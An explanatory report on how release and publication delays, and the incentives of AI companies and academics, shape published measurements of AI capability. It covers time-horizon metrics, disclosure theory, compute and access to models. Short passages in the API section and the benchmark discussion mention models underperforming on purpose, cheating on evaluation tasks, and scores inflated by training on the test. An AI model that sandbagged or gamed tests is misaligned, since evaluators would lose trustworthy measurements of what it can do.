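# Publication Lag and Incentives in Industry and Academic AI Capability Research

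## From training run to published paper

AI capability research measures how often artificial intelligence systems succeed at tasks such as repairing faulty software or diagnosing a patient from a written case. Researchers at AI companies test the systems their colleagues are building, usually before anyone else can use them. University researchers mostly test systems that are already on the market, and their papers appear months after the tests. The two groups are therefore often describing different systems at any given time, though both call them "AI".

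Two delays account for much of the difference. *Release lag* is the time between a model becoming usable inside a company and its public release. *Publication lag* is the time between obtaining a research result and publishing it. The best available system keeps changing during these delays. The *internal frontier* is the most capable AI system inside any company at a given date, released or not. The *public frontier* is the most capable system that outsiders can use at that date. Anyone who can pay for access can test the public frontier, but outsiders know about the internal frontier only from what companies choose to tell them and what a few evaluators with special access are free to repeat.

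### Who does the measuring

A handful of frontier companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems. Many other companies build less capable ones, and some of these, such as DeepSeek in China, publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Staff at these companies know their own unreleased systems, but they know no more about a competitor's than a professor does.

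University groups tend to ask whether a model can do a particular job. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models and found 18,574 from 2022 to spring 2026, about a third of them in medicine.

Independent evaluators outside the companies and universities also test AI models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests how well AI agents carry out long technical tasks, sometimes before a model's release. Epoch AI, a research group, runs its own tests and compiles results from others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models. It also helped run the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

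The division between industry and academic researchers is rough. Companies and universities write papers together, some professors also hold a company post, and companies give some academics early access to models. Researchers also move between companies and outside organizations. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the source of METR's best-known measure, has a footnote that lists one author under Anthropic and adds that the work took place at METR. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind Epoch AI's capability index, and DeepMind researchers helped write it, though Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. A researcher's employer is therefore a poor guide to what the researcher has seen,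 and it is more useful to know when they could first use the model.

### Inside the company

Developers begin by pre-training a model on an enormous body of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples, human ratings and problems that a computer can grade, alternating between refinement and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Training therefore has no clear end date. Staff can use an early version while colleagues keep improving it, and outside testers may get one too.

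Release lag starts when staff can use the model. The AI Frontiers commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) puts this lag at "months" for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Safety testing takes up some of that time, and a company may prefer to keep a useful tool from its competitors for a while. The commentary gives no dates for individual models, so "months" is best read as a general description of the industry.

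During this period the company measures the model, largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, so people can use it to compare models. A high score can be misleading if the test questions are in the training data, or if developers have tuned the model to the test.

The results go into a system card, a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, covers the models' ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, hacking ability and the company's judgment of the remaining risk. A system card is often the first detailed account of a model that outsiders can read, and the company that sells the model writes it.

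Evaluators who come in at this stage work fast. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR (2026) dates its observations of the next version, Mythos 5.2, to September 23 and posted them on November 9, a publication lag of 47 days with no journal involved.

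Companies usually announce and release a model at the same time, but not always. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad from a model that it would not release for months. A release can also be partial. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while only vetted people and organizations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which refuses fewer requests in biology and cybersecurity. The level of hacking ability that researchers can study therefore depends somewhat on whether they have been vetted.

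### Outside the company

After release, a university group can reach the model through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets the group's own software send questions and collect answers. Running the test can be quick. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how a specialist team connects the model, tries it on a small practice set, then runs it six times on each task, for around 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs take a day, but breakdowns, repairs to faulty tasks and checks for cheating stretch the whole process to at least one or two weeks. METR already has its tasks and human comparison times when it starts, whereas a medical group may have to write the cases, recruit doctors to answer them and obtain ethical approval before it can test the model.

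Two choices at this point shape the result, and one is which model to test. *Model lag* is how far the tested model was behind the public frontier on the day of the test. It arises when a better model comes out while the researchers are preparing, or when they pick a cheaper or smaller model than the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor separate these causes, using "temporal lag" for the gap in release dates and "tier lag" for cases where a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of the tested model, was already available.

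The other choice is *elicitation*, the settings used to draw out a model's ability. These include the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, the software around it, and the reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. On some tasks that require a model to act over many steps, METR found in 2024 that changing these settings moved scores much more than changing the model version did, as Gringras and Salahshoor note.

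The group then writes up the study. Many groups first post the manuscript as a preprint on a public server such as arXiv, before any journal has accepted it. A preprint can be online within days of completion, but no referee has checked it. In peer review, a journal or conference sends the manuscript to specialists in the field, who criticize it and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. One round can take months, and if the paper is rejected, the process starts again at another journal or conference.

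Gringras and Salahshoor give an example of the slow route. The first issue of the medical journal *NEJM AI* appeared in January 2024 with manuscripts submitted in early 2023, when GPT-4 was new and no model had a reasoning mode. A new journal has to collect papers before it can launch, so the wait may have been longer than usual. Their own audit took the fast route. It covers papers published up to April 1, 2026, and the first version went online on May 5. Even so, a September revision still gives GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as its examples of the frontier, although the system card for Fable 5.1 came out that month.

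Publication lag ends on the day of publication, but the result keeps aging as people cite it. A paper cited in 2026 may report a 2024 test of a 2023 model.

### Two yardsticks

To say how much capability a delay represents, researchers need a scale that outlasts any single benchmark. Two such scales are in wide use.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Where several models have taken the same tests, Epoch AI can infer which tests are harder, and success on those counts for more. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Developers supply some of the scores and may have picked flattering ones, so Epoch AI adds results from its own and other independent tests to reduce that bias. A highly specialized model can score low on the index and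 still be excellent in its field. Companies can also keep such a scale for themselves, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic has its own version.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured as the time a skilled person needs. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to human time. The fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t = h.

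GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is a measure of task difficulty and does not mean that GPT-5 works unattended for two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon is easy to over-read. METR (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in either direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Growth from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The test also works less well for the newest models.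 In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

With those cautions, the time horizon gives a rough idea of how much AI capabilities change in a few months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that it doubles about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. An eight-month publication lag would cover slightly more than one doubling by the first estimate and two by the second.

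### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a model called A, and a law school tests it.

| Date | Event | Time since staff could use A |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Company staff begin using A | 0 months |
| April 2027 | The company releases A, then the best public model, with a system card | 3 months |
| June 2027 | A competitor releases B, five ECI points higher | 5 months |
| July 2027 | The law school tests A on 200 legal questions, with reasoning mode off and no tools; A answers 55% correctly | 6 months |
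| October 2027 | The authors post a preprint | 9 months |
| March 2028 | A journal publishes the paper | 14 months |

The release lag is three months. The model lag on the day of the test is two months, measured between release dates, or five ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The publication lag is eight months for journal readers and three months for preprint readers.

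A lawyer who opens the journal in March 2028 learns that A, with those settings, got 55% of these questions right in July 2027. The lawyer can know the test date only if the paper reports it, and just 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full did so. The paper does not show how A would have done with reasoning switched on and a legal database to search, how B would have done on the same day, or how the models on sale in March perform. If the public frontier has kept to either of the published doubling times since April 2027, its time horizon is now between three and seven times A's, but that estimate comes mostly from software tasks and may be a poor guide to law. The lawyer has no information about the internal frontier.

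Suppose the abstract concludes that "large language models cannot reliably answer legal questions". This is a *class-level claim*, a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" in general drawn from tests of particular models. It is also an example of *understating*, stating less capability than the evidence supports, because the evidence concerns one model in one configuration. If A had scored 95% and the abstract had concluded that AI can practice law, that would have been *overclaiming*, stating more capability than the evidence supports.

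None of this makes the 55% wrong. As Gringras and Salahshoor put it, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." The newest model might fail the same questions for the same reasons, but only a new test would show whether it does. By then, an engineer at the company that built A has had fourteen months with it and probably works with a successor every day. But unless someone there has also tested A on 200 legal questions with a panel of lawyers, the engineer may know less than the law school about how A handles them.

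## Incentives to publish, withhold, overstate and understate

The law school and the engineer's employer also gain different things from publishing what they know. The law school gets no credit for its 55% until the paper is out, while the company may do better by keeping quiet about its next model until that model is on sale. Economists were studying this difference long before language models existed, and their work gives some idea of when each side will publish, when it will wait, and whether it will be tempted to overstate or understate its results.

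### Credit and profit

The usual starting point is Dasgupta and David's *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), which traces the difference between science and technology to their reward systems. People working in technology profit from a finding by keeping it secret or patenting it, while those working in science give it away. Credit in science goes to the first to publish, which economists call the rule of priority.

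*On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) explains why science would reward whoever publishes a finding first. A funder cannot see how hard a researcher works, and a poor result may come from bad luck as easily as from laziness, so pay cannot depend on effort. A prize for being first gives researchers a reason to work and, because they can claim it only by publishing, to disclose what they find. Other specialists can then check the finding and catch errors. A company that wants profit has little reason to disclose a discovery, because it would have to share the proceeds, and as long as the discovery works, it hardly matters whether a rival has checked it.

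Barba Navaretti and colleagues distinguish science from technology by whether findings are disclosed, not by who funds the research. They count government laboratories that do military research as technology because those laboratories keep their findings secret. By that test, an AI company is doing science when it publishes a paper and technology when it keeps a training method to itself.

Academics competing for priority also hold back partial results, for fear that a rival will use them to reach the main result first. A medical group that has written half its test cases therefore has good reason to say nothing until it has run the test, and then to post a preprint at once. *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (David, 2003) describes rapid disclosure as a way to let other researchers discard unreliable findings and build on sound ones.

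### Why companies publish at all

Companies may publish research, even when secrecy would be profitable, partly because it lets them pay scientists less. According to the literature reviewed in Shvadron's *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025), many scientists like to publish, and some accept lower pay from an employer who lets them. The effect is hard to measure because firms that allow publication may also hire better scientists and pay them more. Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) avoids this problem by comparing the job offers that each scientist received before accepting one. *The Price of Silence* reports that more able and better-trained scientists require a larger pay rise to give up publishing, while scientists who value papers mainly as a way to get their next job require a smaller one. If a company stops publishing, its best researchers should therefore be the most expensive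 to keep.

Reputation is another reason to publish. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), developers of openly released language models describe releasing their work to attract staff and funding. An interviewee at SCB 10X, a Thai company, said that if a model stays internal, "no one will know how good your model is."

Companies also benefit when outsiders build on their published research for free. Shvadron studied the scientific papers of listed US firms from 1990 to 2012 and found that only 7% were cited in the same firm's patents. Another 33% were linked to the firm's patents indirectly, through outside research that built on the paper and was later cited in those patents. One large example is IBM's discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986. Sixteen IBM patents, worth an estimated $146 million, cite the original paper. Another 563, which Shvadron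 values at $1.9 billion, cite the outside research that followed.

Promising discoveries attract both outside interest and company money, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that one causes the other. Shvadron therefore used the fact that journals group papers into issues more or less at random. A paper that happens to share an issue with work by famous authors gets more attention, whatever its quality. Using only this chance attention, Shvadron found that follow-on research led firms to invest more in science, obtain more patents and keep more of their researchers. The gains were larger in young fields. The data stop before the first large language models, but the mechanism easily applies to them. For example, when a university group spends a year testing a company's model on patients' case notes, the company learns from the results without having to pay for the research.

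The drawback of publishing is that competitors read the papers too. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, found that firms produce more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) reports that companies had greatly increased their presence in AI research while corporate science declined in other fields. A thesis by Hartmann offers a partial explanation for this difference, which is that companies hold data that make AI research more valuable to them. A rival who reads the paper still lacks the data. If that is right, publishing becomes riskier as more competitors acquire what they need to use the results.

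These incentives don't necessarily make company papers worse. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) cites Hartmann and Henkel (2020), who found no significant difference in quality between corporate and academic AI research, though they used a limited set of conference papers. A comparison of published papers also leaves out those that companies decided not to publish.

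### Reading silence

If a company has published no result on some ability, outsiders should assume the worst, according to a well-known economic argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out in 1981.

Suppose many companies each know their own model's score on a test, while customers know only that scores run from 0 to 100, all equally likely. A company can prove its score or say nothing, but it cannot lie. If customers assume that a silent company has an average model, they credit it with 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then realize that the silent companies are all below 50 and credit them with 25, so companies between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until every company with a score above zero has a reason to publish. Economists call this process unraveling.

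If publishing has a drawback, the lowest-scoring companies stay silent. Suppose the drawback is equivalent to losing 10 points, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every company below a threshold *t* stays silent. The silent companies then average *t*/2, and a company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way when *t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* is 20. One company in five stays silent, and customers are still right to think poorly of these companies because their average score is only 10.

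Publishing probably harms an AI company more when its score is higher, since competitors most want to hear about surprisingly strong results. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 10 points for scores up to 80 and 60 points for anything higher. Then companies scoring above 80 or below about 54 stay silent, and their average score is about 44. More than a quarter of these silent companies have excellent models, which a customer who takes silence as a sign of weakness will badly misjudge.

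Philip Bond and Yao Zeng's *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives a different explanation for a similar pattern, in which companies with extreme information keep quiet and companies with middling information disclose it. In their theory, a company dislikes risk and does not know who is listening. The same fact might please an investor and alarm a regulator, and the more extreme the fact, the more their reactions differ. The article cites studies showing that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings, and that the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings do not display them. An AI company whose model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems has both investors and regulators listening.

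Silence is also hard to interpret when the company may have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests sometimes come back inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for one with no result. Suppose half of all products are good and 30% of tests are inconclusive. Of every 100 sellers, 35 have a bad result and 30 have no result, and all 65 stay silent. Fifteen of them have a good product, so a silent seller has a 23% chance of having one, compared with zero under unraveling. In AI, companies often lack a test result. The engineer's company, for example, may never have tried its model on legal questions. Even a company that has used a system for months can misjudge it. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety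 organization Redwood Research, that ChatGPT's reception seems to have surprised the people who built it.

Real audiences are also less skeptical than unraveling requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which one player could reveal or withhold a piece of information. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients did not discount silence enough unless they got repeated feedback. If a company withholds a poor benchmark score, most of its readers will probably also read too little into the omission.

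### What companies gain by exaggerating or keeping quiet

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides some of the best direct evidence on motives. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including eleven current or former employees of frontier companies and nine academics. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of which motives exist than of how common they are.

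The more skeptical participants thought that companies have a strong incentive to overpromise, because they answer to investors and not to reviewers. A startup founder said that the big laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which means managing investors' expectations and showing growing revenue. The need to attract staff and customers adds to this pressure. A company can overstate its model's capabilities without saying anything false, for instance by choosing to report the benchmarks on which the model does best.

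Companies also have strong reasons to withhold their work. Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release a model that could speed up AI research itself. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected a public release. Participants mentioned the danger of helping competitors in 12 interviews and the shortage of computing power in ten, since chips that serve customers cannot run experiments. One former frontier-company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Another worry was distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one.

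Fear of government intervention could also lead a company to understate its capabilities. One frontier-company researcher expected that if a company kept such a model to itself, "the FBI would raid them". Participants said government intervention would force capabilities into the open, but a company that expects a raid might equally try to attract less attention.

A company can have these motives at once. It may exaggerate the abilities of the model it is selling while hiding the one it is training, which would lead outsiders to overestimate the public frontier and underestimate the internal one. Determining which error is larger requires evidence as well as theory.

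Competition affects the release of models and the publication of methods differently. Buck and Anders think companies now release models fairly soon after finishing them, because none can risk holding back a leading model while others catch up. But the closer the rivals, the more useful a training method is to them, and the less a company should want to publish it. Buck and Anders also expect the pressure to release models to weaken if one company pulls far ahead, particularly if its own AI is speeding up its research.

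### What academics gain by exaggerating or finding fault

Academics also have a reason to overstate their results, even though they do not need to raise $20 billion as an AI company might. Under the rule of priority, the first group to show that a model diagnoses patients as well as doctors do gets credit that the second group does not. A result on 200 written cases looks more like a discovery if the abstract presents it as a finding about AI and medicine in general.

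In the interviews, though, participants described an academic culture that mostly encourages doubt. They cited decades of broken promises about AI and a peer review system that rewards criticism. One professor told Field and colleagues, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Another academic said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the possibility of explosive AI progress as a crackpot. A researcher at a frontier company thought academics avoided the subject partly for fear of losing funding.

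Failures are also easy to find. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly has about a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong in a set of 60. Each mistake is real, and a striking one makes a good example. Success is harder to establish, because researchers have to show that the model is right most of the time and that it had not already seen the answers in training.

A researcher may have more at stake than one paper. Barba Navaretti and colleagues note that people can resist better knowledge because they stand to lose learning time, status and income by giving up established concepts. One of their examples is medieval Europeans, who could not have accepted Chinese records of sunspots because they believed the sun was perfect. A linguist who has spent twenty years on a theory of why statistical methods cannot capture meaning would be in a similar position when faced with a language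 model that seems to capture it.

Factors other than incentives may also explain the gap between the two groups. Participants told Field and colleagues that people who believe strongly in rapid progress tend to leave universities for frontier companies, which would produce a difference of opinion even if nobody's judgment were distorted. A former frontier-company researcher said company staff are more optimistic because they have watched one confident objection after another turn out to be false. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, and all of them may be partly true.

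### How much a delay hides

If capability doubles every *d* months, someone whose information is *L* months old is behind by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). When one delay follows another, the lags add, so their factors multiply. For example, if a release lag alone would put a reader behind by a factor of two, and the publication lag that follows by a factor of three, together they put the reader behind by a factor of six.

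The two published estimates of *d*, the time horizon's doubling time, are seven months and, more recently, four months. Buck and Anders give several values for *L*. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. They believe the company's first reasoning model, o1, existed at least ten months before its release in September 2024. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after staff began using it, well before any general release. Buck and Anders guess that working inside a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

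| Delay | Months | Factor if capability doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, internal use to published results | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Buck and Anders's guess at the insider's lead | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4, end of pre-training to release | 7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| o1, existence to release | 10 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| The invented law school study, first staff use to journal | 14 | 11.3 | 4.0 |

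The right-hand column suits GPT-4 and o1 better because the four-month estimate describes more recent progress. Keeping a result secret for ten months today would hide a factor of nearly six. The GPT-4 figure is also slightly too high, since a model still needs post-training after pre-training before it is much use.

The cautions about the time horizon apply to all these factors. The 2.5-month guess is even looser, because it covers everything that would help someone make AI safer, including how companies train their models and how trustworthy their managers are. Buck and Anders think that on capability alone, insiders currently have only a small advantage.

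### How much to believe

Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how far an announcement, or the lack of one, should change their belief that a capability exists. Let *p* be the reader's initial probability that it exists, *a* their estimate of the chance of seeing this evidence if it does, and *b* their estimate of the chance of seeing it if it does not. The new probability is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

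A reader might start with a probability of 0.5 that a capability exists and find no academic paper reporting it. If the model is new and papers are slow, an existing capability might have only a 20% chance of having appeared in the literature. Assuming papers never report a capability that does not exist, the probability of finding no paper is 0.8 if the capability exists (*a*) and 1 if it does not (*b*). The reader's probability then falls only to 0.44, so the absence of papers provides almost no evidence at this stage. If a year later the capability would have had an 80% chance of appearing in print, continued absence lowers the original 0.5 to 0.17.

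Suppose the company announces the capability, and that it would do so 90% of the time when the capability is real and 30% of the time when it is not. A reader's belief that the capability is real then rises to 0.75. If the reader still finds nothing in the new literature, that belief should end up at about 0.71, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent.

Silence from the same company would be strong evidence that it lacks the capability. An eager announcer stays quiet only 10% of the time when it has a capability and 70% of the time when it does not, so silence lowers belief from 0.5 to about 0.13. Now suppose a secretive company announces 20% of the capabilities it has and 5% of those it lacks. Its announcements deserve more trust, raising belief to 0.80, but its silence only lowers belief to 0.46. A reader who doesn't know a company's habits cannot tell which of these numbers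 to use.

### Warnings as marketing

On one view, company warnings about dangerous AI are advertising. A company that says its model could help attackers break into power stations is also telling investors and customers that the model is very capable. The warning may also earn the company a reputation for responsibility. If the company withholds the model, outsiders cannot check the claim.

Such warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. They invite regulation, which most advertising does not, and holding back a finished model means giving up sales. This is some evidence that the warnings aren't just advertising, but a company may think the publicity is worth it, especially if it expects any regulation to burden smaller competitors more.

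Another reply is that people express the same fears when they have no commercial reason to. Twenty of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They spoke anonymously, and more than half did not work at a frontier company. One frontier-company researcher said that leaders raised these worries internally and encouraged staff to think about them. The interviews are decent evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are correct, since people who believe in very powerful AI are more likely to join these companies and to agree to an interview about it.

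The marketing argument is that a company would warn about a dangerous capability even if the danger were not real, because the warning helps sales. Under Bayes' rule, this at most makes the warning uninformative. If the company would issue the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, a reader who initially gave the danger a probability of 0.5 should stay at 0.5. Concluding that the capability is fake requires other evidence, such as an independent test that the model failed.

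### Predictions that evidence could refute

Almost any behavior fits some motive on this list, so the motives are useful only if they lead to predictions that could turn out wrong.

1. If easy failures and older models are behind much academic pessimism, papers with negative conclusions should test weaker models, relative to the public frontier of the day, than papers with positive ones. If both kinds test equally good models, the pessimism must have another source.
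2. Many published failures should disappear when someone repeats the test on a newer model with better elicitation. Failures that survive would suggest that the original authors had found a real limit.
3. If companies flatter their models, independent testers should usually get lower scores than the companies reported. Scores that matched, or erred equally in both directions, would count against this.
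4. Company leaders who exaggerate for investors should make forecasts that turn out too high. If events keep pace with the forecasts, either the sales motive is weak or the leaders' inside knowledge makes up for it.
5. Closer competition should shorten the release lag for models and lengthen the delay before companies publish their methods. If both delays move in the same direction, something other than competition is probably driving them.
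6. Companies should be slowest to disclose their most extreme results, good or bad. Prompt publication of a result that would alarm regulators and help competitors would be hard to reconcile with the theory that silence is safest.

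## What outsiders can see

Outsiders can check most of these predictions only if they can use the models and find out how companies tested them. Their ability to do either depends on money, hardware, what companies allow and, since June 2026, export controls.

### Models and computing power

Companies now build nearly all the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. The count uses Epoch AI's hand-compiled list of models that set records, have historical importance or attract many citations. A small model that a university trains to answer a scientific question will rarely qualify, so the figures are better evidence about who builds leading systems than about who studies them.

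Computing power has also shifted toward companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Epoch AI counts chips instead and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

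These companies rent out many of their chips, including to universities, so owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about half for research and training and half to serve customers. It puts Google DeepMind at about 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab at 1 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. Together, the five used a little over a third of the world total that Stanford HAI reports, which is consistent with the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

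In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in April 2024. Most relied on their university's own machines, where they could typically use four GPUs (the chips that run AI models) for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting computers. The survey was small, and the team recruited people through social media and word of mouth, but Allen and Taufer still relied on it in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* in November 2026.

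*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger sample, 5,889 papers about large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median was again four GPUs. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs were used, and where the team could compare a paper with its author's account, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated.

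More surprisingly, Hao and colleagues found no strong link between the number of GPUs and whether the authors worked in a company or a university, most likely because companies rarely submit their largest experiments to conferences. An earlier survey of more than 500 AI researchers also raises doubts about how much a shortage of chips limits academics. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, found more concern about talent and data than about computing power, with few differences between industry and academia. However, many of those researchers were working on problems that did not need a frontier model.

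Public programs help some groups. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers computing time, supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations center. But from 2014 to 2023, 71% of users of the country's shared research computers came from the most research-intensive universities, which are already well equipped.

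A group with four GPUs has far too few to train a frontier model, but it can test one from an ordinary laptop because the model runs on the company's computers. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of knowledge. It also warns that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce proprietary models. For researchers examining these models, the terms of access matter more than the number of chips they have.

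### Chat windows and programming interfaces

A chat subscription is the cheapest way to use a leading model. It is good enough for finding out whether the model can do something at all, but bad for measuring how often it succeeds. Someone has to type in every question, and the company decides what instructions and tools the model has. If the model in the law school example would answer 55% of all such questions correctly, a test of 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 200 questions the margin falls to about 7 points, but few people want to type that many into a chat window several times.

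People who use a model only through chat also miss much of what it can do as an agent, working through many steps with tools. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), a proposal for physicists, estimates that the chatbot form reveals only "a small fraction" of those capabilities. It says most individuals can afford subscriptions to the best models, but that they are a substantial burden for junior researchers. Building custom agents requires API access, which can cost much more, and the proposal calls for grants and institutions to pay for it.

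The API was also the most common way for developers to release notable models in 2025, accounting for 45 of the 95. It lets a researcher choose an exact version and reasoning setting, run thousands of questions automatically and report what was tested. Price is one limit on this work, and there are several others:

- Companies withdraw old versions. Once a version is gone, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider lasting access to superseded models important for independent replication.
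- Companies often hide a model's full reasoning and show a summary or nothing. Charnock and colleagues note that the full text can help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming.
- Safety filters can block a request that the underlying model could handle, which makes the model look less capable than it is. Limits on the number of requests can also leave a study too small to support a firm conclusion.
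- Terms of use commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, which rules out some experiments on how capabilities spread from one model to another.

Companies offer academics free or discounted access, but academics cannot always use what they are awarded. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programs in September 2026, six of them run by frontier companies. Nine programs stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether anyone used it or what came of it. Lavinda expected to find many hidden entry requirements but found only three.

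Lavinda received a 25-seat workspace for a research team but then had difficulty getting approval from the university, whose policy required it even for free AI tools. A request for approval received an automatic ticket but no substantive answer in the 18 days Lavinda observed. This is one researcher's account of one university, but any such wait can add to the model lag.

Governments can also cut off access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). DW reports that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, and that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A university group halfway through a study of Fable 5 would have had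 to pause until access returned.

### Open weights

Open-weight models remove most of these obstacles. A researcher who has downloaded one can keep the same version for years, read all its reasoning, train it further and examine its internal calculations. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in the papers they studied.

The largest models are hard to run. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, while four Nvidia A100 chips with 80 gigabytes each provide only 320 gigabytes. Many groups therefore use a smaller model, or pay another company to run the large one and give up some control over the settings.

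Open weights also do not show how a developer made the model. Researchers usually cannot see the training data, so they cannot rule out that the test questions were in it. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had fully open-source code.

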